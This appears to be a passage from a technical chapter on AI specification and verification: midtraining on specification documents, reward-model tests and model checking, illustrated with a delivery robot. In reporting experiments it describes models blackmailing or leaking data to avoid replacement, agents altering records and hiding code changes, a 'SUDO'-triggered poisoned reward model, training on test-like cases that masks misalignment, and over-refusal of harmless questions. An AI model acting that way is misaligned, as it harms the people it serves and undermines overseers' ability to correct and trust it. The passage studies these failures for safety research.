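The axioms remove none of the robot's four original candidates. Raters preferred trip Y to trip X by 62% to 38%, and all four candidates rank Y higher. No preference was unanimous, and none concerned a damaged box. If the operator learned that every rater would rather have an intact box than a broken one, Pareto optimality would remove w = 0 and w = +0.5, as the owner's constraints did, but both w = −2 and w = −1.2 would still pass. Removing those two candidates would depend on knowing the raters' view of damage, which the axiom can't supply.

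Axioms about rankings also ignore how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this information can be missing from the comparisons too. In one population, everyone values answer b 0.69 points above answer a. In another, half the people value b 6.9 points above a, and the other half value it 0.69 points below a. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both populations choose b two thirds of the time. The average advantage of b is 0.69 points in the first population and 3.1 in the second, and making the second population more extreme can widen this gap without limit. No learning rule that uses only the pooled choices can recover the average in both cases.

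This impossibility depends on pooling different people's choices. If the operator records who made each choice and asks each person several times, the operator can see that the second population consists of people who almost always choose b and people who choose it a third of the time. Even then, whether a strong preference should outweigh several weak ones is a normative question.

A reward model can also satisfy every axiom and be wrong because the raters are wrong. Suppose the raters see only the number of parcels and the driving time for each route, and the fastest route is so rough that it breaks the contents of the boxes. If every rater prefers that route, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score it higher than the others. The operator could find the mistake by checking the refund records or opening some of the boxes.

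## Putting the specification into training

An operator can also use the constraints earlier, to influence which of the equally good fits training produces. The robot's candidates kept their starting values of w, which were near 0, so almost none would choose Y over Z. If w started near −2 instead, almost all would meet both of the owner's constraints and fit the training trips just as well.

Putting the specification into a formula only requires changing a number. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows which ones to change so that it avoids broken boxes. Developers can instead train the model on texts about the specification before showing it any demonstrations.

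### Documents first, demonstrations second

Developers usually build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. Some developers also write down the behaviour they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution.

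Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suspect that fine-tuning often generalises badly because the demonstrations underdetermine the principles behind them. They therefore generate varied documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it, and train the model on these as ordinary text before fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

Suppose a language model picks the robot's trips. The documents might include a memo about refunds, a complaint from a customer whose vase arrived broken, and a manual that explains why a broken box matters more than a delivered parcel. The demonstrations would still show only choices like Y over X, where neither trip causes damage. The operator hopes the model will treat these choices as the work of a dispatcher who also avoids damage, and will turn down Z.

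Li and colleagues illustrate the method with chats about cheese, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste. Li and colleagues wrote one specification for each of the first two explanations. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents about affordability and another on documents about America, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. Averaged over four random seeds, the first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

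The documents might have had this effect without any cheese, since a model that trains on many texts in favour of American things may come to favour them anyway. Li and colleagues checked this with models that got the documents but no cheese chats, and these showed the values less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test. If T measures how strongly a model shows the value, they calculate

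[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also gets the cheese chats, and the second is their effect on a model that doesn't. If the documents determine how the model generalises from the cheese chats, the difference should be positive.

Baines and colleagues calculated it for six models and both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for America (0.16) but none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had the largest effect for affordability (0.20) and none for America. The team used one seed per model and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so this isn't an exact replication, but the cheese experiment now looks like weaker evidence than it did in May 2026. An operator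 who only wants intact boxes may not mind whether the documents work alone or through the demonstrations, but only an effect through the demonstrations would show that the documents resolve an ambiguity in them.

### A test with more at stake

Li and colleagues also used a test from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which a language model manages a company's email in a simulation. The model receives information that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification for this experiment explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, without email or other tools.

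The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action. The comparison method fine-tunes the model on demonstrations that include written reasoning but uses no documents.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Comparison method | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar figures, except that Qwen3 with documents took a harmful action 11% of the time. That leaves only a small advantage over the comparison method, for which they also measured 14%.

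The advantage depends on how many demonstrations are available. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or word fragments) and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. On Qwen3, the comparison method caught up at the high end of this range, where both methods came close to zero. Li and colleagues say the documents may add little when a developer can do a lot of reasoning training, although a harder test might still show a difference. They ran this comparison with only one seed.

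### Rules with and without reasons

A specification can explain its rules as well as list them. The rule "Never take the cobbles" does not cover a gravel track that breaks just as many boxes, but adding "because they break boxes" gives the model a reason to avoid the gravel too. A separate rule about gravel would have the same effect, but the operator would have to think of gravel first.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the explained version. Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem better at preventing this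 mistake, but subrules are a reasonable choice for an operator who can anticipate the cases.

Including reasons in demonstrations also helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the test. This reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to operate transparently and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

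The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of examples, so Kutasov and colleagues conclude that its reasoning caused the difference in results. This is likely but not certain, because the extra instructions may also have changed what the assistant did instead of giving in. In one of their examples, it decides to document the situation and object through proper channels.

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a dataset in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It contained 3 million tokens, about 28 times fewer than the largest set of temptations. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. The rate of harmful actions was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

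They also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate in one scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, though the tasks in that training were also meant to make the model harmless.

### OpenAI's negative result

Other training may undo the effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of text in which AI systems face a choice and act well. A second copy trained on the same amount of text in which they act badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, programming and similar questions.

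The first copy did best and the second worst on multiple-choice questions that resembled the texts. On most of the chat tests, these two did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. The three did not differ significantly on average when they acted as agents.

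The texts came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that they help even when developers add them only in the last 1% of a base model's training. OpenAI's experiment suggests that this benefit may not last through a company's usual reasoning training.

However, OpenAI's experiment differed too much from Li and colleagues' to count as a failed replication. Its texts were fictional scenarios about AI systems, written as news articles, papers or film plots, and they did not explain a specification. OpenAI lists knowledge of the model's specification among the things it had not tried. It also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the texts, so there were no demonstrations of good behaviour for the texts to clarify.

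The difference between stories and specifications probably doesn't explain everything. Kutasov and colleagues reduced harmful actions with only 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems. They followed the stories with ordinary chat fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI used long reasoning training. This later training may matter more than the type of document.

### A few conflicting demonstrations

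Baines and colleagues examined later training more directly, with an invented task in which a language model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model could be motivated to follow a charter, which has rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, or to hire the cheapest crew. In the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations, both motives lead to the same choice. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter when the two motives led to different choices.

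| Documents before fine-tuning | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About following the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About hiring the cheapest crew | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column supports Li and colleagues' main claim better than the cheese example does. The demonstrations are identical in all three rows, and the documents raise the result from 5% to 90%. But 164 conflicting demonstrations were enough to reduce that 90% to 13%, despite 190 million tokens of training before fine-tuning.

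Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting examples reverse the preference in either direction. This is slightly too strong, because the model in the bottom right cell still chose the cheapest crew more often than it followed the charter (46% to 38%). Documents also gave more protection in the email test. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5 took a harmful action 31% of the time with documents and 65% without. With documents and no contradictions, the rate was 6%.

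The robot's formula shows why a few examples can matter so much. Suppose the operator starts w at −2 and trains on 10,000 comparisons, of which 9,800 involve no damage. In the other 200, raters compare Z with Y and choose Z 73% of the time. Only these 200 affect w, and the best fit is w = +0.5. If the operator adds a penalty of (w + 2)²/2 to the loss to pull w towards −2, w still ends up at 0.44. A starting value has a lasting effect only where the data provide no information. Language models are far more complicated than this formula, but the same reasoning may explain much of the result.

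Rules that appear in the documents but not in the demonstrations are another weak point. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, and Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five. In the demonstrations, the assistant always followed the charter, even when another crew was cheaper. On cases decided by the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules but gave no worked examples.

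Switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks without written reasoning, a newer Gemma model followed the charter only about 8 percentage points more often with the documents than without them. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

These experiments show that the documents can fail, but not how often they fail in commercial models. They used an invented task and mostly one seed per condition, and the large companies may have better methods.

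### When a later check is still necessary

Training with documents about the specification can reduce the number of candidates an operator needs to train. If the documents make most candidates acceptable, the operator may need only three instead of thousands. This training can also use requirements that are too vague to test, such as "respect customers' property", because the documents can discuss the phrase and give examples.

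Training on the specification can't replace checking a constraint that has to hold. To rely on training alone, the operator would have to know that the demonstrations cover the constraint, that none contradicts it, and that later training won't weaken it. A dispatcher who accepted a few broken boxes in the Christmas rush may have supplied enough conflicting examples to cancel the effect of the specification documents. The operator should search the demonstrations for trips with broken boxes before paying for any training, but will find only the kinds of conflict they search for.

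Training on a specification may also have side effects that a careful reading of it wouldn't reveal. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how far each model's behaviour shifted on the other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these shifts, with a correlation of 0.05. A measure based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

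The check has to look at what the model does. Baines and colleagues questioned the two charter-trained models, one of which had followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. The two scored about the same on knowledge of the rules and were about equally likely to answer that they put rules before profit. Questioning the robot's dispatcher about broken boxes could miss the same kind of difference, so the operator has to sample the dispatcher's choices of trips.

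The operator should also keep the test cases out of training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its blackmail rate close to zero by training on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic has since found other failures in new simulated settings, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

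Skipping the check is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. If the documents describe a friendly tone for delivery messages, the operator can wait for customers to complain about a rude message. For broken boxes, the operator could instead write the documents about cobbles and gravel and save trips with steep ramps or wet parcels for the check.

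## Checking reward models against the constraints

The number of comparisons needed to check a constraint depends on the form of the reward model. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one well-chosen comparison can show whether the model satisfies the constraint for every possible trip. If the reward model is a neural network, a comparison checks only the case it covers, so the operator has to choose test cases and estimate how often the model fails.

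### An exact test for linear rewards

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) set out to build a test that uses a short list of questions to check whether any robot's values match a person's. In the exact version, a robot's values match if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. The test assumes that the person can write that function down, that the robot always acts optimally under some reward function of its own, and that both functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

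Let θ be the robot's list of weights. In a state s, let a be an action that is best for the person and b an action that isn't. Φ(s, a) is the average discounted total of each feature if the robot takes a and then follows the person's best policy. The robot's values match the person's if

θ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0 for every such s, a and b

Each inequality limits the weights to one side of a boundary, a region called a half-space. The inequalities are strict because weights that are all zero would otherwise satisfy them, and a robot with those weights might do anything.

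A robot that meets all these inequalities is certain to act as its owner wants, but a robot that fails one may still do so. Suppose the owner likes the first two of three routes equally and dislikes the third. A robot that ranks the first route highest, the third next and the second last will always take the first, which suits the owner, but it fails the inequality that requires the second route to rank above the third.

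Many of the inequalities are redundant because others imply them. Brown and colleagues find the redundant ones by linear programming. They leave out one inequality and search for weights that satisfy the rest but violate it. If no such weights exist, the test doesn't need that question. In a small grid world where the robot should reach a goal quickly and stay out of the water, two comparisons were enough to test any robot.

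### The owner's constraints as comparisons

The robot's owner has stated only two constraints rather than a complete reward function, but each constraint is also a half-space. A comparison of two trips tests a constraint if and only if the trips differ in the way the constraint describes. The table uses trip Y, which delivers 2 parcels in 5 minutes without damage and earns a reward of 1.5.

| Constraint | Inequality | Trip to compare with Y | Reward of that trip | Requirement |
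|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage never raises the reward | w ≤ 0 | 2 parcels, 5 minutes, 1 broken box | 1.5 + w | at most 1.5 |
| One damaged box outweighs one delivered parcel | 1 + w < 0 | 3 parcels, 5 minutes, 1 broken box | 2.5 + w | below 1.5 |

The candidates with w = −2 and w = −1.2 meet both requirements, as they did when the operator read w from the formula. Starting from a different trip would give the same answers, because in a linear reward one more broken box always changes the total by the same amount.

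A candidate that violates a constraint can still pass a badly chosen comparison. For example, a candidate with w = −0.7 violates the second constraint but ranks trip Y above trip Z, in which a box breaks.

The second question makes the first redundant if p, the weight on parcels, is positive, because the second constraint, p + w < 0, then requires w to be negative. But a badly trained candidate might have p = −1 and w = +0.5, which satisfies the second constraint and violates the first. The operator can therefore drop the first question only after checking that p is positive.

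If the operator can see each trip's score, three trips are enough to calculate all three weights. A candidate that gives 1 to X, 1.5 to Y and 0 to Z must have weights of 1 for a parcel, −0.1 for a minute and −2 for a broken box. The operator needs comparisons only if a supplier reveals which trip scores higher and nothing else.

### Two environments that stand for all the others

Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can be enough to check a robot's behaviour in infinitely many others, even though its behaviour in one environment may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. This holds if the environments have the same states and the person's reward for each state stays the same. The actions, transition probabilities and starting points may differ, and the reward doesn't have to be linear in known features.

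The tester rescales the person's rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In each test environment, the robot can either stay in its current state or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. In the first environment, the chance of the best state is slightly below the current state's rescaled reward, so the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is slightly above that reward, so the robot should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in both environments from every state must have nearly the same rescaled rewards as the person.

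Suppose the robot can be at the depot, at an intact delivery or at a broken one, ignoring driving time. If w is −2, these states are worth 0, 1 and −1, so the depot's rescaled reward is 0.5. The robot should stay at the depot if the gamble has a 45% chance of an intact delivery, and accept the gamble if the chance is 55%. If the discount factor is 0.9, a margin of 0.05 guarantees that the robot's total rescaled reward is at most 1 below the best possible. A perfect total would be 10.

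The test uses two environments however many the result covers, but the robot has to supply a decision for every state in both. The proof also does not cover a robot that values all states equally, which could pass by luck.

A greater difficulty for the operator is that the test requires the owner's complete reward function, so an owner who knows only that a box matters more than a parcel can't use it. Under a candidate with w = −1.2, for example, gambling at 45% is the better choice, so the candidate fails even though it meets both of the owner's constraints.

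### Approximate tests

When people can't write down their reward function, Brown and colleagues estimate it from comparisons of simulated drives. They then reuse these comparisons as test questions, after removing redundant ones and those where the estimated difference in reward is too small to matter.

With a simulated person answering, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. However, the correct classifications came from more than 1,000 comparisons collected in the same way. The result therefore shows that a short test can reproduce the classifications of a long one, but not that it can predict how a car will drive.

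A pilot study with the researchers' own preferences reached at best 72% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers labelled a reward function as aligned if a drive that was optimal under it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this procedure is unjustified, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

### Paired tests for neural networks

Brown and colleagues point out that the features can come from a neural network whose last layer is linear. Many reward models have this form, including Banerjee and colleagues' heads, which have 2,048 weights each. Each comparison still defines a half-space of acceptable weights. But nobody knows which combination of the 2,048 features represents a broken box. That combination may change with the route or the wording, so a candidate that passes with one description of a trip can fail with another.

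The operator can test the constraint on many pairs of inputs that differ only in the constrained property. Suppose the reward model scores written trip reports, and the constraint is that damage never raises the reward. The operator takes a report, makes one version in which all the boxes arrived intact and another in which one arrived broken, and compares the scores. If the version with the broken box scores higher in even one pair, the model violates the constraint.

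Changing only one thing takes care. Adding a sentence about damage also makes the report longer, and a bonus for long reports could hide the penalty for damage, so both versions should have a sentence about the boxes, of about the same length. The operator should also include pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the van. If the colour changes the score as much as a broken box does, the model has hardly learned to penalise damage, even if the intact version usually wins.

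The pairs should cover several amounts of damage, because a network might penalise the first broken box and reward the fourth. To check the trade-off limit, the operator needs pairs in which the second report has one more parcel and one more broken box.

One counterexample is enough to show that a candidate violates a "never" constraint, but no number of passed pairs proves that it always satisfies the constraint. If a candidate passes 300 randomly chosen pairs, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such pairs. With 30 pairs, the limit is about 10%. Neither figure applies to trips unlike those in the sample.

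When an operator tests a whole pool of candidates, some are likely to pass by luck. Suppose 20 candidates each fail on 2% of pairs, and the operator tests each of them on 100 pairs. Any one candidate has a 13% chance of passing all 100. If their results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes them all. The operator should therefore test the candidate it selects again on new pairs.

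### Rewording tests

A paired test changes the facts and keeps the wording as similar as possible. A rewording test checks whether the ranking depends on words that shouldn't matter, by changing the wording while keeping the facts the same.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on 2,312 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. For each comparison that a model ranked correctly, the researchers located the words in both responses that most affected the score. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite those words without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times. In a second test, they added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and praise to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs of phrases.

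| Reward model | Correct before any change | Correct rankings reversed by rewording | Correct rankings reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 (4B) | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver (7B) | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward (7B) | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The researchers searched for changes that would fool each model, so these are not failure rates for ordinary rewording. They are still relevant to an operator who plans to train a policy on the reward model, because reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well. Beaver's original accuracy was close to guessing, so many of its correct rankings may have been lucky and easy to reverse.

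Some reversals may not be mistakes. The study reports no check by human readers that the rewritten responses kept their meaning. In one example, the rewritten advice to someone who drinks to relax opens with "Wow", which some people would find less tactful. A reader might also reasonably trust an answer less if an added phrase warns that it is misleading. An operator who copies the method should show people a sample of the reversed pairs and count as mistakes only those that people would still rank in the original order.

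The fourth model has a flaw that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know the word that triggers it. Its developers corrupted 10% of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would disrupt its rankings. It was the most accurate of the four on the original comparisons, but adding "SUDO" reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

A developer may be able to repair a model that fails. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* added a learned correction to each model's score, based on patterns in its internal activity. On the harmlessness data, the correction restored the right ranking in 81 to 100% of the test pairs reversed by added phrases, but in only 21 to 65% of those reversed by rewording. A repaired model needs to be tested on new kinds of cases, because the correction may fix fewer of them. For one model, it fixed 20.5% of the rewordings written by GPT-4o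 and 17.8% of those written by Claude. For added phrases, the share fell from 81.3% to 68.7% when the correction had not been trained on the phrases.

### Tests across different preferences

A reward model should ignore some changes in wording but respond to others. If a customer writes that they are in a hurry, a faster trip should score higher than it does for a customer who doesn't mind waiting.

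*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests both requirements on language models' answers. The benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four answers to the same request in different styles. Each answer has a prompt for which it is the most suitable of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. One item concerns the meaning of "armed robbery". A short, formal answer suits someone who asks for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

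The best of 24 reward models ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The highest score for picking the most suitable of four answers was 49.3%, where guessing would get 25%. A reward model can therefore judge general quality well and still follow a stated preference poorly.

Zhou and Li also measure how often a reward model ranks all four answers the same way under all three phrasings. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had the best pairwise accuracy and gave the same ranking 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model prompted to rank the answers, was almost as accurate (69.8%) but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time.

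Consistency is of little use without accuracy, so the operator should look at both figures. A reward model that ignored the prompt would give the same ranking every time, which would make it 100% consistent but no more accurate than guessing.

Language models wrote the prompts and answers in *RMGAP*, and the answers differ only in style. A good result therefore doesn't show that a reward model obeys a constraint about facts, such as damage. *RMGAP* also paraphrases only the prompts, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* rewords only the responses, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

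The operator can combine this design with the paired test by running the same damage pairs under different customers' requests. The ranking of fast and slow trips should change from customer to customer, but the intact delivery should never score lower than the broken one. This might reveal a candidate that generally penalises damage but stops when a customer writes "as fast as you can, whatever it takes".

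### Comparison with a second reward model

All these tests require the operator to know what to vary. The operator can find problems that nobody thought of by comparing the reward model with a second one and looking at the cases where the two disagree most.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* contains the clearest example. Its prompts specify how much weight the language model should give to harmlessness and to helpfulness. When asked which animals people can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and other game if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. As with the yogurt question earlier, the reward model used in training favoured refusals of harmless questions, while a held-out reward model penalised them.

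The training data may explain this. The reward model learned from comparisons about harmlessness, in which a refusal is often the better response because the request is dangerous. If refusals of harmless requests are rare in the data, the rules "refuse" and "avoid harm" fit it about equally well. The reward model was also based on GPT-2, from 2019, so one based on a newer language model may not make the same mistake.

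The disagreement doesn't show which reward model is right. A refusal harms nobody directly, so the first model may have measured harmlessness correctly in a narrow sense. Somebody has to decide whether an unnecessary refusal should count against a response. If it should, that can become a constraint with its own paired test, in which a useful answer to a harmless question must score higher than a refusal. The test also needs dangerous questions on which the refusal must score higher, or a reward model that penalises every refusal would pass.

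A second reward model can also show that a policy has adapted to the particular reward model used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored existing responses from several training methods with held-out reward models. The method it proposes stayed ahead, but results collapsed for another method, which fine-tunes a language model on responses labelled with their reward scores.

When two reward models agree, the operator learns less, because they may share an error, especially if they differ only in their seed.

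For the delivery robot, the equivalent of an unnecessary refusal is staying in the depot, where it can never break a box. If staying earns 0, delivering one parcel by the smooth road in five minutes should earn more, and it earns 0.5 under all four candidates. When the only route is sure to break the box, staying should earn more than delivering. A broken delivery over the cobbles earns −1.2 with w = −2 and −0.4 with w = −1.2, so both remaining candidates pass this test too.

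## Checking policies against a specification

A reward model only scores trips, while the policy determines which trips the robot makes. A robot whose policy was trained on an acceptable reward model can still break too many boxes, because reinforcement learning may not find the best policy for that reward. The number of broken boxes also depends on the streets, so to check a policy the operator needs a description of the environment as well as a requirement.

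### Calculating how often a policy succeeds

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a policy meets a requirement in a known environment. The first step is to describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving to each next state after each action. Labels mark the states that the requirement mentions.

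Suppose the robot has one box to deliver. The cobbles break one box in ten. The road never breaks a box, but it is closed one time in five, and then the robot has to return to the depot and choose again. The model has four states: at the depot, back at the depot after a closure, delivered intact, and delivered broken.

The second step is to fix the policy, for example "take the road, but take the cobbles if the road was closed". Only chance then determines what happens next, so the model becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. The checking program starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The chain therefore leaves out states that the policy never reaches.

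The operator then states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for what happens over time. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses a version called PCTL, in which the operator could write either of these:

P≤0.05(◇ broken)

P≥0.95(¬broken U intact)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so the first line limits the probability that the robot ever delivers a broken box to at most 5%. U means "until", so the second line requires a probability of at least 95% that the robot delivers an intact box and breaks nothing before then.

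The last step is to calculate the probability that the robot delivers the box intact. Let x be this probability if the robot always takes the road. It succeeds at once 80% of the time and otherwise starts again, so x = 0.8 + 0.2x, which gives x = 1. If it switches to the cobbles after a closure, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

| Policy | Breaks the box | Delivers it intact | At most 5% broken | At least 95% intact |
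|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 0% | 100% | passes | passes |
| Road, then cobbles after a closure | 2% | 98% | passes | passes |
| Always take the cobbles | 10% | 90% | fails | fails |
| Stay at the depot | 0% | 0% | passes | fails |

For larger chains, a program such as the open-source model checker Storm solves one equation per state. Gross notes that the result covers the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas a simulation estimates the probability from sampled runs.

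Whether a policy passes depends on what the operator counts as one run. A robot that delivers each box intact with 98% probability gets through a day of ten deliveries without damage only 82% of the time, so its policy can meet a requirement applied to each delivery but fail the same requirement applied to a whole day.

The result also depends on the probabilities in the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes models that accept a range instead of an exact probability. If the operator knows only that the cobbles break between 5% and 20% of boxes, the second policy delivers intact between 96% and 99% of the time, so it passes for any value in that range.

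The number of states is the main practical limit. Volk and colleagues model a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and the raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

A policy that matches its training data more closely can still do worse on a requirement. Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks, without the usual training, and correct them using a list of optimal actions. In one run, the corrections raised the network's agreement with the list to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about fuel reserves. After the language model received the model checker's result, its next version of the network met the requirement. A requirement may depend on the few states in which a network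 disagrees with the data.

### A hundred policies from one dataset

Model checking can also establish whether several policies behave alike. In 2001 Leo Breiman described the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but rely on different variables. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the idea to policies that learn from the same data and produce identical Markov chains for a given requirement, but differ internally.

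In Gross and colleagues' environment, a simulated taxi has to take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. The first job is fixed, and each later passenger appears at random at one of four places. The researchers used Storm to calculate an optimal policy for completing five jobs, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

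The 100 policies fell into ten classes, each with its own behaviour. The 82 policies in the largest class all complete five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 failed the requirement, and some never complete five jobs, but a single check is enough to remove them. The data contained an optimal action for every state, so these failures come from imperfect imitation, not gaps in the data.

The check can't separate the 82 policies, because they behave identically. To find internal differences, Gross and colleagues measured how much a network's output changes when each of ten inputs, such as the fuel level or the taxi's position, changes slightly. They ranked the inputs by importance, then took five policies with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

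| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best policy among the allowed actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

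With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policies 1 and 3 always fail, although the three were indistinguishable with five. The training data presumably contained no state in which the taxi had finished five jobs and still had a sixth to do, so the data did not determine what the networks would do there. The robot's data left its weight w undetermined for the same reason.

It is less clear that the importance rankings explain much of this divergence. In the examples Gross and colleagues list, every policy ranks the same input first, and many of the rankings differ only by a swap or two further down. They also didn't test five policies with the same ranking for comparison, so any five of the 82 might have diverged as much.

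In a majority vote, the taxi takes the action that most of the five policies choose in its current state. This works up to seven jobs, even though only one of the five policies is certain to succeed at seven, because policies that make mistakes in different states can outvote each other's mistakes. At eight jobs the vote always fails, so every possible run must include a state where the wrong action wins. Picking one of the five policies at random succeeds with probability 0.046 on average at eight jobs, and policy 2 succeeds with probability 0.23. Averaging reward models has the same weakness when they share an error.

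Someone who expects the taxi to do seven jobs doesn't need a vote, because the same check with seven jobs in the model identifies policy 2. Testing somewhat beyond the expected conditions is sensible, because a policy that can barely handle seven jobs has no margin for an eighth.

### When a good policy exists but nobody has chosen it

The last row of the table measures something different from the others, so its much better results are not directly comparable. Gross and colleagues combined the five policies into a permissive policy, which in each state allows any action that at least one of the five would take. This leaves some choices open, so the result is a smaller decision process instead of a Markov chain. Storm then calculated the highest probability of success that any policy could reach using only the allowed actions, and this was 1 for up to ten jobs.

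The delivery robot shows how this can happen when every member fails. Suppose a trip has two stretches, and on each the robot can take a safe road or cobbles that break one box in ten. One candidate takes the road and then the cobbles, and the other does the reverse, so each breaks 10% of its boxes. The permissive policy allows both routes on both stretches. Its best version takes the road twice and breaks nothing, while its worst takes the cobbles twice and breaks 19% of its boxes.

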